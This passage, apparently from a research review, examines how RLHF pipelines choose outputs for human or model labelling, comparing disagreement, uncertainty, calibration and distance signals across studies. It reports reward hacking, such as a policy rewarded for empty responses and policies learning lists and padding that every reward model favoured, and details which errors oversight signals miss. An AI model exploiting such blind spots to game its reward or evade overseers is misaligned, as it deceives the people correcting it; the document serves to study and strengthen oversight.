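where w₀ and w₁ are the groups' shares of the batch and u₀ and u₁ are their average scores. Four prompts with scores of 0, 0.1, 0.8 and 1.0 would split in the middle. The line depends only on how the scores in a batch compare with each other, so the ensemble labels some prompts even when it is unsure about nearly all of them. In the experiments, between 19% and 66% of each batch went to the labeller.

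The program also chooses pairs differently for the two groups of prompts. For a prompt that goes to the labeller, it takes the response that one randomly chosen ensemble member scores highest and pairs it with the response for which the members disagree most about the difference in reward between the two. For the other prompts, the ensemble labels the pair it ranks most confidently. The policy trains on both kinds of label, but the ensemble trains only on the labeller's.

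The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length, with the number of labels in brackets. GPT-4 Turbo, which was not the labeller, graded the responses. Online DPO labels two random responses to every prompt. SEA is an earlier method that also mixes the two kinds of label, but it does not use disagreement to decide which kind each prompt gets.

| Policy | Before training | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
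|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.1% | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.7% | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.1% | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |

AERO matched or slightly beat SEA with 30–40% fewer labels. AERO's advantage over online DPO is harder to interpret, because online DPO sampled two responses per prompt, while AERO and SEA sampled 20. That advantage also disappeared on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, where the 8-billion-parameter model's style-adjusted scores were 17.2 with AERO, 17.7 with online DPO and 17.0 with no preference training.

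To test the routing itself, Singhal, Huang and Fayek sent the same average share of prompts to the labeller but chose them at random. AERO did better in all three pairs of runs. This is some of the best evidence that disagreement is useful while a policy is changing, but AERO's advantage may come as much from avoiding bad machine labels as from getting good labels from the labeller. Random routing gives the labeller less informative prompts, and it also makes the ensemble label prompts on which its members disagree, which probably adds more wrong labels to the policy's training.

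Another test casts doubt on how much the extra labels mattered. When only the 15% of prompts with the most disagreement went to the labeller, the policy reached a 66.2% win rate with 10,400 labels. Sending 65% of prompts gave 66.8% with 39,800 labels, and AERO's usual setting gave about 64% with 27,000. Nearly four times as many labels therefore raised the win rate by only 0.6 percentage points, though each fixed share was run only once and the labeller also did the grading. The test did not include random routing at 15%, so it does not show whether it mattered which prompts were sent.

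### What routing leaves unchecked

With AERO, the labeller never sees the prompts on which the ensemble agrees. An audit found that the ensemble's labels on such prompts matched the labeller's 76.4% of the time, but it required extra labels on every pair it checked, which a developer trying to save labels would not collect. In the three main runs with the one-billion-parameter model, the policy trained on 99,700 labels from the ensemble. At the audit's error rate, about 23,500 of them would have been wrong.

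Keeping these labels out of the ensemble's own training stops the ensemble from reinforcing its mistakes but doesn't correct them. If all the members favour a certain kind of bad response, the policy learns to produce more of it, and the labeller never sees it. An overseer who reads only what goes to the labeller would miss it too, because they would see only the prompts that divide the ensemble.

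*CoAct* describes a way to check some of the confident answers. The policy attempts each mathematics or physics problem eight times, and the method measures confidence by how many attempts reach the same final answer. Part of the labelling budget goes to the least consistent answers. The rest goes to consistent answers, which the method selects for coverage by choosing problems that are far, in the model's internal representation, from those where the labeller has already confirmed the model's answer.

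In the last of four rounds with Llama3-8B, 83–87% of the confident answers chosen by distance were wrong, depending on the task. Of the least consistent answers in the same confident group, 70–74% were wrong, and the rate for randomly chosen answers was substantially lower. The rates are high partly because the model was weak, but they show that distance can reveal mistakes that the model makes consistently. The labeller, GPT-5, had the correct answers to work from, but most requests to a chatbot have no answer key. Distance would also miss a confident falsehood on a familiar topic, because such a falsehood would lie close to confirmed answers.

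CoAct also produced better policies than random selection, but its method of selecting outputs was usually not the main reason. With 300 labels per round, Llama3-8B scored 43.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 34.6% with random selection. But CoAct also trained the model on answers it had labelled itself and new problems it had written. Without these additions, the model scored 36.4%, so selection accounted for about a fifth of the gain. Selection alone did no better than random on harder mathematics problems (12.0% against 12.1%), but it provided about 60% of the gain on physics problems.

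### A test that random selection won

*Random Is Hard to Beat* tests Muldrew's two-stage rule with online DPO. The random baseline also drew pairs from the current policy's responses and had the same budget. The policies had 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and the tasks covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The labellers ranged from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5, and in each setting the labeller also graded the policy.

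The experiments covered 27 combinations of task, policy and labeller, with about three runs of each method. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of them, although many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. It was ahead in all six combinations that used a model from the GPT-5 family:

| Task | Policy | Labeller | Random | Muldrew's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
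| General instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| General instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| General instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |

These are win rates against the starting policy, so 50% means no improvement. By this measure, Qwen2.5-7B barely improved when trained on the pairs that Muldrew's rule selected.

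The rule was also slow, although the stronger objection is that it did not help. Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random choice. The researchers conclude that such an overhead is hard to justify, which is true when a model supplies the labels. When humans supply them, the overhead matters less because, at $3 per GPU-hour, the extra time costs about 14 cents per cycle, probably less than a single careful human judgment.

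The paper calls Muldrew's rule uncertainty-based, but its last step picks the pairs that the policy ranks most confidently, and Lin and colleagues had already found that it can do worse than random selection. The researchers did not test an ensemble or a coverage rule, and they leave diversity-based selection to future work. Their results are good evidence against using Muldrew's rule by default, but they do not show that active selection in general fails.

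### Simulated robots

Research on simulated robots has dealt with policy drift for longer, because a robot in training stores its past behaviour and much of it comes from policies it no longer follows. In *DUO* (2025), Feng, Jiang and colleagues score each stored stretch of behaviour by how likely the current policy would be to repeat it:

O = Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where aₜ is the action the robot took at time t and sₜ is the situation it was in. They sample only behaviour with an above-average score, and favour the highest scores. This keeps old recordings that are still relevant, whereas a rule that uses only recent recordings would throw them away.

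The method forms pairs from these recordings and discards every pair on which all ensemble members favour the same clip. It ranks the rest by the difference between the highest and lowest predicted probabilities, then groups similar pairs and selects one from each group for labelling. On simulated walking and object-handling tasks, it outperformed earlier methods with the same number of labels, and each component contributed. The filter is a reasonable way to save labels, but it also removes every pair on which all members are wrong, including pairs C and D in the earlier example.

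*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* compares five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 labels each. It does not test drift, because the candidates for labelling come from a fixed pool and the policies train only afterwards. Of the three selection scores tested (entropy, disagreement and mutual information), only mutual information let active selection match or beat random choice for all five methods. The policies trained on the resulting reward models performed about equally well, even though some reward models predicted preferences better than others.

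### Why the results differ

The DeepMind result and *Random Is Hard to Beat* use different baselines, so they conflict less than they seem to. Asghari and colleagues' tenfold saving is relative to labelling the starting policy's responses. The random baseline in *Random Is Hard to Beat* already uses the current policy's responses, so it resembles their online method. Both sides of the comparison in *Random Is Hard to Beat* would therefore share any part of the tenfold saving that comes from fresh responses. The closest tests of selection alone are DeepMind's comparison of online and information-directed training and AERO's comparison with random routing. Both favour selection by disagreement, but in both, the same labeller provided the training labels and evaluated the results.

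The experiments also differ in how they use labels. In the DeepMind experiment and in AERO, each label helps train a reward model or ensemble, which then scores many responses that the labeller never sees. A label that corrects an error in the reward model or ensemble can therefore improve many later updates to the policy. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, labels go straight into DPO, and each one serves mainly as a training example. The experiments on fixed collections showed that the most informative pairs are often not the best ones for training a policy. Asghari and colleagues also tried training without a reward model, and it performed much worse than their online method.

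The rules also differed in how many pairs per prompt they could select from. The DeepMind rule had 16 responses to a prompt, which make 120 possible pairs. Muldrew's rule had two responses per prompt, so it selected mostly among prompts.

The same result can look large or negligible depending on the measure. In AERO's test with different shares of prompts, 10,400 and 39,800 labels led to win rates less than one point apart. A researcher who counted the labels needed to reach a 66% win rate could report a nearly fourfold reduction, but one who compared two methods at the same number of labels in that range would probably find no difference, because additional labels of any kind had little effect. Asghari and colleagues measured labels needed, while *Random Is Hard to Beat* compares win rates after a fixed amount of training.

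How much the choice of selection method matters seems to depend more on the model's room for improvement on the task than on its general strength. In *CoAct*, the best and worst methods ended 9.0 points apart on GSM8K with Llama3-8B but only 1.3 points apart with the stronger Qwen3-4B, which started at 88% and had little room to improve. On the physics problems, where Qwen3-4B started at 36%, the gap was 9.8 points, compared with 6.4 for Llama3-8B. No policy in these language-model experiments had more than 9 billion parameters, so they give little direct evidence about the largest current models.

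The experiments suggest that selecting outputs by disagreement can save labels when the disagreement comes from a diverse ensemble, there are many responses to choose from, and the labels train a reward model that the developer keeps using. They give less reason to expect savings from rules based on the policy's own confidence. Most of the experiments measure only how well the policy scores, not whether the chosen labels would have shown an overseer the policy's worst failures.

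### Overoptimisation despite fresh labels

Collecting labels throughout training does not prevent overoptimisation. In the four rounds that Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran, overoptimisation shrank but never disappeared. They varied how they combined labels from different rounds and where they restarted the policy, so their results don't show whether a rule for choosing which outputs to label would have reduced it further.

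Asghari and colleagues saw performance rise and then fall sharply in earlier forms of online training, even with new labels in every batch. They prevented the fall by adding a small positive constant to the policy's training signal. Without the constant, the signal for each response in a pair is the reward model's predicted probability that it wins, minus one half. If one response has a 70% chance, the signals are +0.2 and −0.2. Adding 0.05 makes them +0.25 and −0.15, so the policy learns more from the better response than it unlearns from the worse one. Since this fix did not change how they collected labels, outdated labels were probably not the main cause of the fall.

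*Random Is Hard to Beat* also tests each policy on seven standard benchmarks that played no part in training, to check for damage that win rates can miss. On the harmlessness task, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points with random selection when the labeller was Beaver, a reward model trained to judge safety, and 12.4 points when the labeller was a weak general reward model. With Muldrew's rule, its scores hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the rule may make training more stable for fragile models.

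That benefit is uncertain. The results with Beaver varied so much between the three runs that they are consistent with one run losing about 28 points and the other two losing nothing. If every run had a one-in-three chance of collapsing under either method, all three runs of a method would avoid collapse 30% of the time. The advantage also did not extend to general instructions. With a strong reward model as the labeller, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-1.7B lost more than 9 points on average under both methods. With the weak reward model, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points under Muldrew's rule and gained 1.1 under random selection.

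In the harmlessness task, Gemma-2B's average response shrank from 206 characters to none as it trained with Beaver. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the policy was winning more than 70% of its comparisons with the starting policy. The win rate was misleading, and a person who read any of those responses would have noticed the failure at once. An empty response is harmless, which may be why Beaver rated it higher. The labels were never out of date, because Beaver labelled the current policy's responses throughout. Choosing different pairs would not have helped, because Beaver itself was rewarding empty responses.

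## Do the signals find the reward model's mistakes?

A selection rule can save labels without finding many mistakes, because a pair may be useful for training even if the reward model already ranks it correctly. To test whether high disagreement or uncertainty marks the responses that a reward model scores wrongly, researchers have to compare the signal with independent evidence of quality, such as an answer key, a stronger model or a person's judgment. This matters for oversight because, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains, an AI judge will often be weaker and cheaper than the system it checks. Its uncertainty therefore has to show when it needs further guidance, but language models report their own uncertainty unreliably.

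Average disagreement over all of a policy's responses can rise during training, and a developer can treat that rise as a sign that the policy has drifted. But disagreement only helps the developer choose which responses to label if, within a batch, the reward model is wrong most often on the responses with the most disagreement.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran the founding study, *Helping or Herding?*, at Google. They pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, the copies differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts,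 answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that stay faithful to a source document.

On ordinary test pairs, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed more when the team used their scores to choose responses. When two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time on both the Reddit and the assistant task. Models with different pretraining also gave a chosen response a much lower score than the model that had chosen it. Models with the same pretraining repeated more of that model's overestimate, and the gap remained at larger model sizes.

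Reinforcement learning widened these differences. Every 2,000 steps, the team sampled five responses per prompt from the policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty, and it was lower between models with different pretraining. This supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion about ensembles built from one pretrained model and is a reason for caution about the lower-compute ensembles in AERO and the DeepMind experiment.

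Average disagreement therefore rises with policy drift. Eisenstein and colleagues did not check whether the responses with the most disagreement were the worst, but they did compare scoring responses by the members' average with scoring them by that average minus the standard deviation. If disagreement reliably marked overrated responses, subtracting it should have ranked those responses lower and improved the choice. The two rules gave similar results, and the plain average was usually the best or close to it.

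Making the ensemble's members more varied helped more than a penalty did. On Reddit summaries, the responses that a single 3-billion-parameter reward model scored highest beat the starting policy's responses 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five reward models with the same pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and using five with different pretraining raised it to 90%.

### Habits that every member rewarded

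The team then looked for changes in the trained policies' writing. They trained the policies against the more varied kind of ensemble, whose five members had different pretraining, and against each member alone.

| Task | Change after training against the ensemble | Human-labelled data |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant answers | Lists rose to about half of all answers | Lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers |
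| Reddit summaries | Length doubled | Preferred summaries were slightly longer |
| Reddit summaries | Overlap with the original post doubled | Labellers slightly preferred more copying |
| Faithful summaries | Summaries became shorter and left out numbers | No preference labels for this task |

Policies trained against individual members learned the same behaviors, although only three of the five produced lists as often as the policy trained against the ensemble. Averaging could not remove a preference the members shared.

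The lists are the most worrying case. They were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so a developer could not have learned from comparing the two that the reward models favoured lists. Even a small random sample would have caught this failure, because anyone who read a few dozen of the policy's answers would have noticed the lists.

The choice of evaluator also affected how much overoptimisation the team found. Their main evaluator was a larger T5 model trained on the same human labels as the reward models, so it could share their errors. When they instead used PaLM-2, which was not trained on those labels, they saw more cases in which the win rate fell as the policy moved away from its starting point.

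### Why members agree far from the data

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where a comparison could go either way, but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation moves the policy's responses away from that boundary and into regions where all the ensemble members can make the same extrapolation error.

A simple example shows how this happens. Suppose longer summaries won slightly more often in the labelled data, and three ensemble members learned that each extra character adds 0.02, 0.03 or 0.04 to the reward. These invented numbers give the following predictions for two pairs of summaries:

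| Difference in length | Reward gaps | Predicted chance that the longer one wins | Standard deviation of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 characters | 1, 1.5 and 2 | 73%, 82% and 88% | 6 points |
| 300 characters | 6, 9 and 12 | 99.8%, 99.99% and over 99.99% | 0.1 points |

The reward gaps differ much more for the second pair, but the predicted probabilities are nearly identical because the logistic function flattens out. The variance of the predicted preference, the score that Christiano and colleagues and the DeepMind team used, is therefore almost zero for the comparison least like the labelled ones.

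Measuring disagreement in rewards would give the second pair a higher score, so a selection rule based on rewards might select it for labelling. Penalising that disagreement would not correct the ranking, however. The average gap is 9 and the standard deviation is about 2.4, so subtracting one standard deviation still leaves the longer summary ahead by about 6.6.

Eisenstein and colleagues warn that the same problem may affect other methods that don't account for distance from the data. They name dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and records how much the prediction changes, and epistemic neural networks, the kind of ensemble that DeepMind used. The fixed random networks in DeepMind's version may reduce the problem, but its win rate does not show whether the pairs with the most disagreement were the ones the reward model ranked wrongly.

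### A more favourable result with simulated labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They compared averaging the ensemble members' scores with two cautious rules, one that uses the lowest score and one that penalises disagreement. According to Afrin and Shihab's summary, the cautious rules substantially reduced overoptimisation, particularly when the labels were noisy. For the penalty to have helped, the members must have disagreed on many overrated responses.

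Coste and colleagues used simulated labels, while Eisenstein and colleagues used human ones. Smaller models may be able to learn most of a simulated labeller's preferences, so their remaining errors would come largely from limited data and noise, and would differ between ensemble members. Human preferences may depend on things that none of the members represents, such as whether a claim is true, and the members would then share the resulting errors.

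The Google team also optimised harder. They trained each policy roughly to convergence at several strengths of the KL penalty, whereas Coste and colleagues tracked the reward and the KL divergence during training. Partway through a run, a policy may not yet produce the highest-scoring responses possible at its current KL divergence, which are the ones most likely to exploit the reward model.

### Audits of existing reward models

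Afrin and Shihab, whose algebra shows that a shared error cancels out of disagreement, measured how much real reward models share. They took four from three model families and had them score responses written by two small language models. They estimated each one's errors by comparison with a separate reward model from a fourth family. Their formula for the number of independent models that J correlated ones are worth is

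J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between errors. The four models were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.55. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth fewer than two.

These figures depend on the model used for comparison. Afrin and Shihab compared two such outside models and found that the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, scoring errors identified with one model would often not have counted as errors with the other.

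A second audit avoided this problem by using exact answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each school mathematics problem, five reward models scored them, and several rules each chose one answer per problem. Of the 120 test problems, 44 had at least one correct answer among the 32. Averaging the scores picked a correct answer for 12 of those 44, averaging with a penalty for disagreement did so for 13, and the best single reward model did so for 9.

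Disagreement therefore helped with one more problem out of the 32 that averaging had missed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The language model got only 3% of its answers right, so the test had little power to separate the rules. The test measured how well the rules chose responses, and a signal that does this poorly could still be useful for choosing what to label. Afrin and Shihab also trained policies on pairs selected by disagreement, but three runs were too few to show a benefit or rule one out.

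### Errors on familiar data

Uncertainty is somewhat informative about errors when the responses resemble the training data, although Gleave and Irving found only a weak link. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested more methods on three collections of rated responses. They used each method to predict the ratings, ranked the responses by the method's uncertainty, and measured its error on the half with the lowest uncertainty.

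Their own method predicts an interval for each rating, in three steps:

1. The reward model predicts a series of cut-off values that divide the likely ratings into equally probable bands.
2. On rated responses held out of training, a program counts how many neighbouring bands it must join to include the true rating.
3. It takes the number of bands that covers 90% of those responses and joins that many for every new response.

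A response gets a wide interval if many different ratings are plausible under the model. The table gives the average squared error for the half of responses with the narrowest intervals and, for comparison, for a random half.

| Collection | Random half, no uncertainty estimate | Ensemble | Dropout | Calibrated intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.611 | 0.433 | 0.437 | 0.387 |
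| UltraFeedback (overall quality) | 1.481 | 0.473 | 0.949 | 0.383 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) | 0.173 | 0.110 | 0.073 | 0.013 |

All three signals selected responses with lower error than a random half, but some of the improvement came from choosing easy cases. On UltraFeedback, the ensemble's squared error was 68% lower, while the unexplained share of the variation in ratings fell only from 44% to 37%. The responses with the lowest ensemble uncertainty had ratings close to one another, so large errors were unlikely. The calibrated intervals did better, leaving 21% unexplained.

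The 90% coverage is guaranteed only if new responses come from the same distribution as the ones used for calibration. Policy drift breaks that condition, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe drift may make the intervals unreliable. They also say in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but all the results they report come from fixed datasets.

Another study on fixed data supports the same conclusion. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) sent uncertain pairs to a stronger language model and let the reward model rank the rest. On reward-model benchmarks, this was clearly more accurate than sending the same number of random pairs. The stronger model improves accuracy only when it corrects a wrong ranking, so the uncertain pairs must have contained more errors it could correct than the random pairs did.

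*RewardUQ* (2026) compared several ways of estimating uncertainty and found that the best one depended on the case. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten small output layers gave different rewards to the same benchmark answers, even though they were trained on top of one language model with the same labels. The experiment does not show that such models disagree more where their scores are wrong.

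### Calibration while the policy changes

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested whether a judge's uncertainty stays accurate during training. They used mathematics problems so that they could check every response against an answer key. Their judge, a 26-billion-parameter model built by their company, FuturixAI, reads a problem and a response and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct, without seeing the key.

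Before training, they corrected the judge's probabilities with

r = σ(a · log(p/(1 − p)) + b)

where p is the original probability and σ is the logistic function. They fitted a and b on 1,024 labelled responses from other models and then froze them. The fitted values turn a probability of 90% into 85%, and 50% into 36%.

The corrected probability served as the reward for a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, which wrote 25,600 responses over 100 training steps. To measure calibration error, the researchers sorted the responses into ten groups by predicted probability, compared the average prediction in each group with the share of correct answers, and averaged the differences. The error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 in a second run that used probabilities from the ordinary next-word predictions of the judge's underlying language model.

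The judge's average prediction stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout the run, so the policy did not learn to exploit the judge. When only one of eight responses to the same problem was correct, the judge gave it the highest score 59.3% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

Calibration was worse on hard problems. In another run, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on the 1,758 problems that the starting policy had solved in at most three of eight attempts. On average, the judge gave answers a 0.28 probability of being correct, but only 17% were. It gave a probability above 0.5 to 65% of the correct answers and to 9–10% of the wrong ones. Wrong answers were about five times as common as correct ones, so roughly two in five of the answers it rated above 0.5 were wrong.

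They had fitted a and b on problems of mixed difficulty, and the correction did not work on a set where most answers were wrong. They suggest refitting it on about 100 labelled answers to hard problems. A similar refit for code, using fixed data, cut the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. It may therefore be worth using a few labels to check the signal whenever the prompts or the policy change.

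Code also produced many confident errors, which uncertainty sampling would pass over. Among code answers that the judge originally rated above 90%, only 74% were correct, compared with 87–94% for mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this to the limits of reading code without running it, since a judge may be unable to tell that an unusual input will make the program fail.

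Good calibration would not identify individual mistakes either. If a perfectly calibrated judge gives each of 1,000 answers a 95% probability of being correct, about 50 of them are wrong, and the score does not show which. Unlike in most chatbot training, each answer in the experiment was either right or wrong, so label noise could not blur the signal. The evidence comes from one run per reward, with one small policy.

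### Distance from familiar responses

Eisenstein and colleagues called for signals that explicitly represent how far responses have moved from the labelled data. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, tested one. Their reward model compresses each response into a list of numbers, and its training favours keeping information that predicts human preferences and discarding the rest. If h is the list for a new response, and the starting policy's responses have mean μ and covariance Σ, the squared distance is

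D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which has much the same form as ActiveDPO's score. It measures a change relative to the usual variation. Twenty extra words count as a distance of 2 if length typically varies by 10 words, and as a distance of 10 if it typically varies by 2.

If the starting responses follow a normal distribution, only 1% of them should lie beyond a known threshold. The program flags any response beyond it, and the share of flagged responses measures how severe the reward hacking has become. Across four language models and 15 datasets, Miao and colleagues found that hacked responses were consistently outliers, while non-hacked responses from the trained policy stayed close to the starting policy's.

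This result is encouraging because reward hacking often involves padding, excessive caution or imitating a style, and all the members of an ensemble can reward these habits. However, GPT-4 judged which responses were hacked, so the result covers only failures that GPT-4 can detect. This distance, like others measured in a model's internal representation, could also miss a confident falsehood in a familiar style.

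In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report a case in which distance and disagreement would have prioritized different outputs. They trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with DPO at three strengths of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. They then trained each version against an ensemble of three reward models and tracked its accuracy on school mathematics. The version with the strongest penalty produced the most disagreement among the reward models (2.09, compared with 1.80 for the weakest) and, by their measure, the most reward hacking. A coverage rule would have given that version the lowest priority, because its responses were closest to the reward models' training data (an average distance of 0.163, compared with 0.175 for the weakest).

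The evidence for this is weak. With only three settings, a measure with no link to the penalty would still rise in perfect order one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues' measure of hacking adds up the moments when reward exceeded accuracy, each relative to its starting value, but reward was lower for most of the training. In one run the gap reached −3 million, probably because they divided by a starting accuracy close to zero. They also describe the correlation between disagreement and the gap only in words, as moderate, higher and highest. The experiment is a reason to record both signals in the same run, but not to discard distance.

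*CoAct* provides better evidence that distance helps find mistakes. Most of the confident answers it chose for being far from confirmed ones were wrong, as judged by an answer key rather than by another model's labels of what counts as hacking.

### Searching for misjudged responses

Disagreement, uncertainty and distance can only rank existing responses, but a developer can also search for responses that the reward model misjudges. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, do this with two language models. They steer one, which writes responses of the kind people prefer, toward wording that the reward model scores low. They steer the other, which writes responses of the kind people reject, toward high scores. A response counts as a failure if the reward model ranks it incorrectly against the original response it is compared with.

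This kind of search can expose errors shared by a whole ensemble, because it starts from human labels and not from the scores alone. But it depends on the new responses being as good or as bad as intended. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check this, and suggest that people could label the results.

The search was much better than random edits or language model rewrites at finding good responses that the reward model underrated, which the other two methods mostly failed to find. It was only about as good as they were at finding bad responses that the reward model overrated, which matter more for overoptimisation.

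Adding the failures increased the training data by about 10%. The new reward models were on average more robust when another language model padded responses, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled harmful words, but they did slightly worse with capital letters. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other.

Pathmanathan and Huang note that the search produces examples of failures without explaining them, and that it cannot find every failure. It may also find responses that the current policy would never write. To deal with this, a developer could look for the policy's own responses that resemble the failures and send those to labellers.

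### Which errors each signal catches

| Signal | Errors it has caught | Errors it has missed, or gaps in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | Some errors on familiar data (Pan and colleagues); overrated responses in simulations (Coste and colleagues) | Lists, padding and copying that all members reward (Eisenstein and colleagues) |
| Uncertainty of one model | Wrong rankings on benchmarks (Xu and colleagues); wrong mathematics answers during training (Agnihotri and Kapoor) | Confident errors in code and on hard problems (Agnihotri and Kapoor) |
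| Calibrated intervals | Large errors on familiar data (Pan and colleagues) | No test with a changing policy |
| Distance | Hacked responses that GPT-4 recognises (Miao and colleagues); consistent mistakes in mathematics and physics (*CoAct*) | No test on falsehoods in a familiar style |
| Deliberate search | Good responses with low scores (Pathmanathan and Huang) | Many bad responses with high scores |

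The experiments on reward hacking suggest that errors like the one on pair C in the earlier example, where every member overrated an unfamiliar format, are common in practice. A developer who selects outputs only by disagreement will tend to miss them.

None of these experiments shows a signal catching pair D, the confident falsehood in a familiar style. The closest case is the code that FuturixAI's judge rated as almost certainly right but that failed its tests. Finding that kind of error took an outside check. People who do this check need the time and tools to run the code, because it may look correct to them too when they read it.

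## What is known from training with human labellers

A selection rule that reduces the number of labels needed from a simulated labeller may not do the same with people. A simulated labeller is always available and applies one standard to every pair, while people contradict one another, work at their own pace and often don't check facts. Few experiments have used human labellers to compare selection rules, but projects that trained on human labels show how policy drift and close comparisons affect how useful each label is.

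### Contractors comparing video clips

In their 2017 experiments on simulated robots and Atari games, Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as they needed and asked people to label the pairs on which three reward models disagreed most. Contractors did most of the labelling and typically took three to five seconds per pair. Each robot task used 700 human labels and each game used 5,500, which took people between 30 minutes and five hours to provide.

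The team then changed parts of the method one at a time. On some tasks, the agent learned better when pairs were chosen at random instead of by disagreement. This is evidence about selection, because the team still collected labels throughout training and changed only how it chose the pairs.

Collecting all the labels at the start of training worked badly, which is evidence that drift matters. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from early play, and the agent then pursued that part. Choosing better early clips to label could not have supplied comparisons of later play.

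Both of these tests used computer-generated labels. The runs with human labels, only one per task, all chose pairs by disagreement, so the well-known result that choosing by disagreement can do worse than choosing at random doesn't come from human labellers.

The human runs show how people differ from a simulated labeller. On most robot tasks, a human label was worth 50% to 100% as much as a computer-generated one. On the games, a set of human labels often did about as well as a set of computer-generated labels that was 40% smaller. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the contractors made mistakes, applied different standards and worked at an uneven rate.

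The uneven labelling rate matters because the policy drifts during training. If a contractor labels several hundred pairs in one sitting, most of them show the policy at a single stage. The plan was to collect labels quickly at first, then halve the rate each time the amount of training doubled. One contractor departed from this schedule, which caused irregular progress on a hopping robot.

Human labels also had an advantage in the driving game Enduro, where an agent playing at random rarely passes another car. People preferred clips in which the agent made any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their labels played better than one trained on the game's own score.

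Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns, but this depends on how long each label takes. If each comparison took five minutes, as Gleave and Irving assumed for summaries, 5,000 labels would take more than 400 hours.

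### Weekly labels at Anthropic and Meta

AI companies later dealt with drift in language models by collecting new labels as they trained. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic did this. Crowdworkers chatted with 52-billion-parameter models and chose between two responses at each turn. The table shows the three stages in which Anthropic collected helpfulness data, and how often a reward model trained on all the data predicted the crowdworkers' choices on held-out pairs from each stage.

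| Stage | What wrote the responses | Comparisons | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The starting model | 44,000 | 74% |
| Best-of-n | The starting model, usually with the best of 16 responses as scored by an early reward model | 52,000 | 70% |
| Online | Policies trained with RLHF, updated about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | 67% |

To test whether the newer responses helped, the team trained one policy on the 44,000 base comparisons and another on a mixture of about 15,000 comparisons from each stage. The datasets were about the same size, and all other settings were identical. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

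This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, because people supplied the training labels and judged the results. It supports labelling the outputs of better policies. It doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly updates, since a third of the mixture came from best-of-n sampling, which doesn't require a retrained policy.

Anthropic also had to keep the candidate responses varied, because reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses more alike and leaves labellers with fewer differences to compare. The team therefore deployed several versions of the policy to crowdworkers at once, taken from different points in training and different weeks.

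Even with fresh labels, crowdworkers' ratings stopped matching the improvement that the reward model predicted as the online policies trained. The online comparisons also covered only helpfulness. Anthropic collected none from attempts to provoke harmful answers at that stage, so the weekly updates did not keep the harmlessness labels current.

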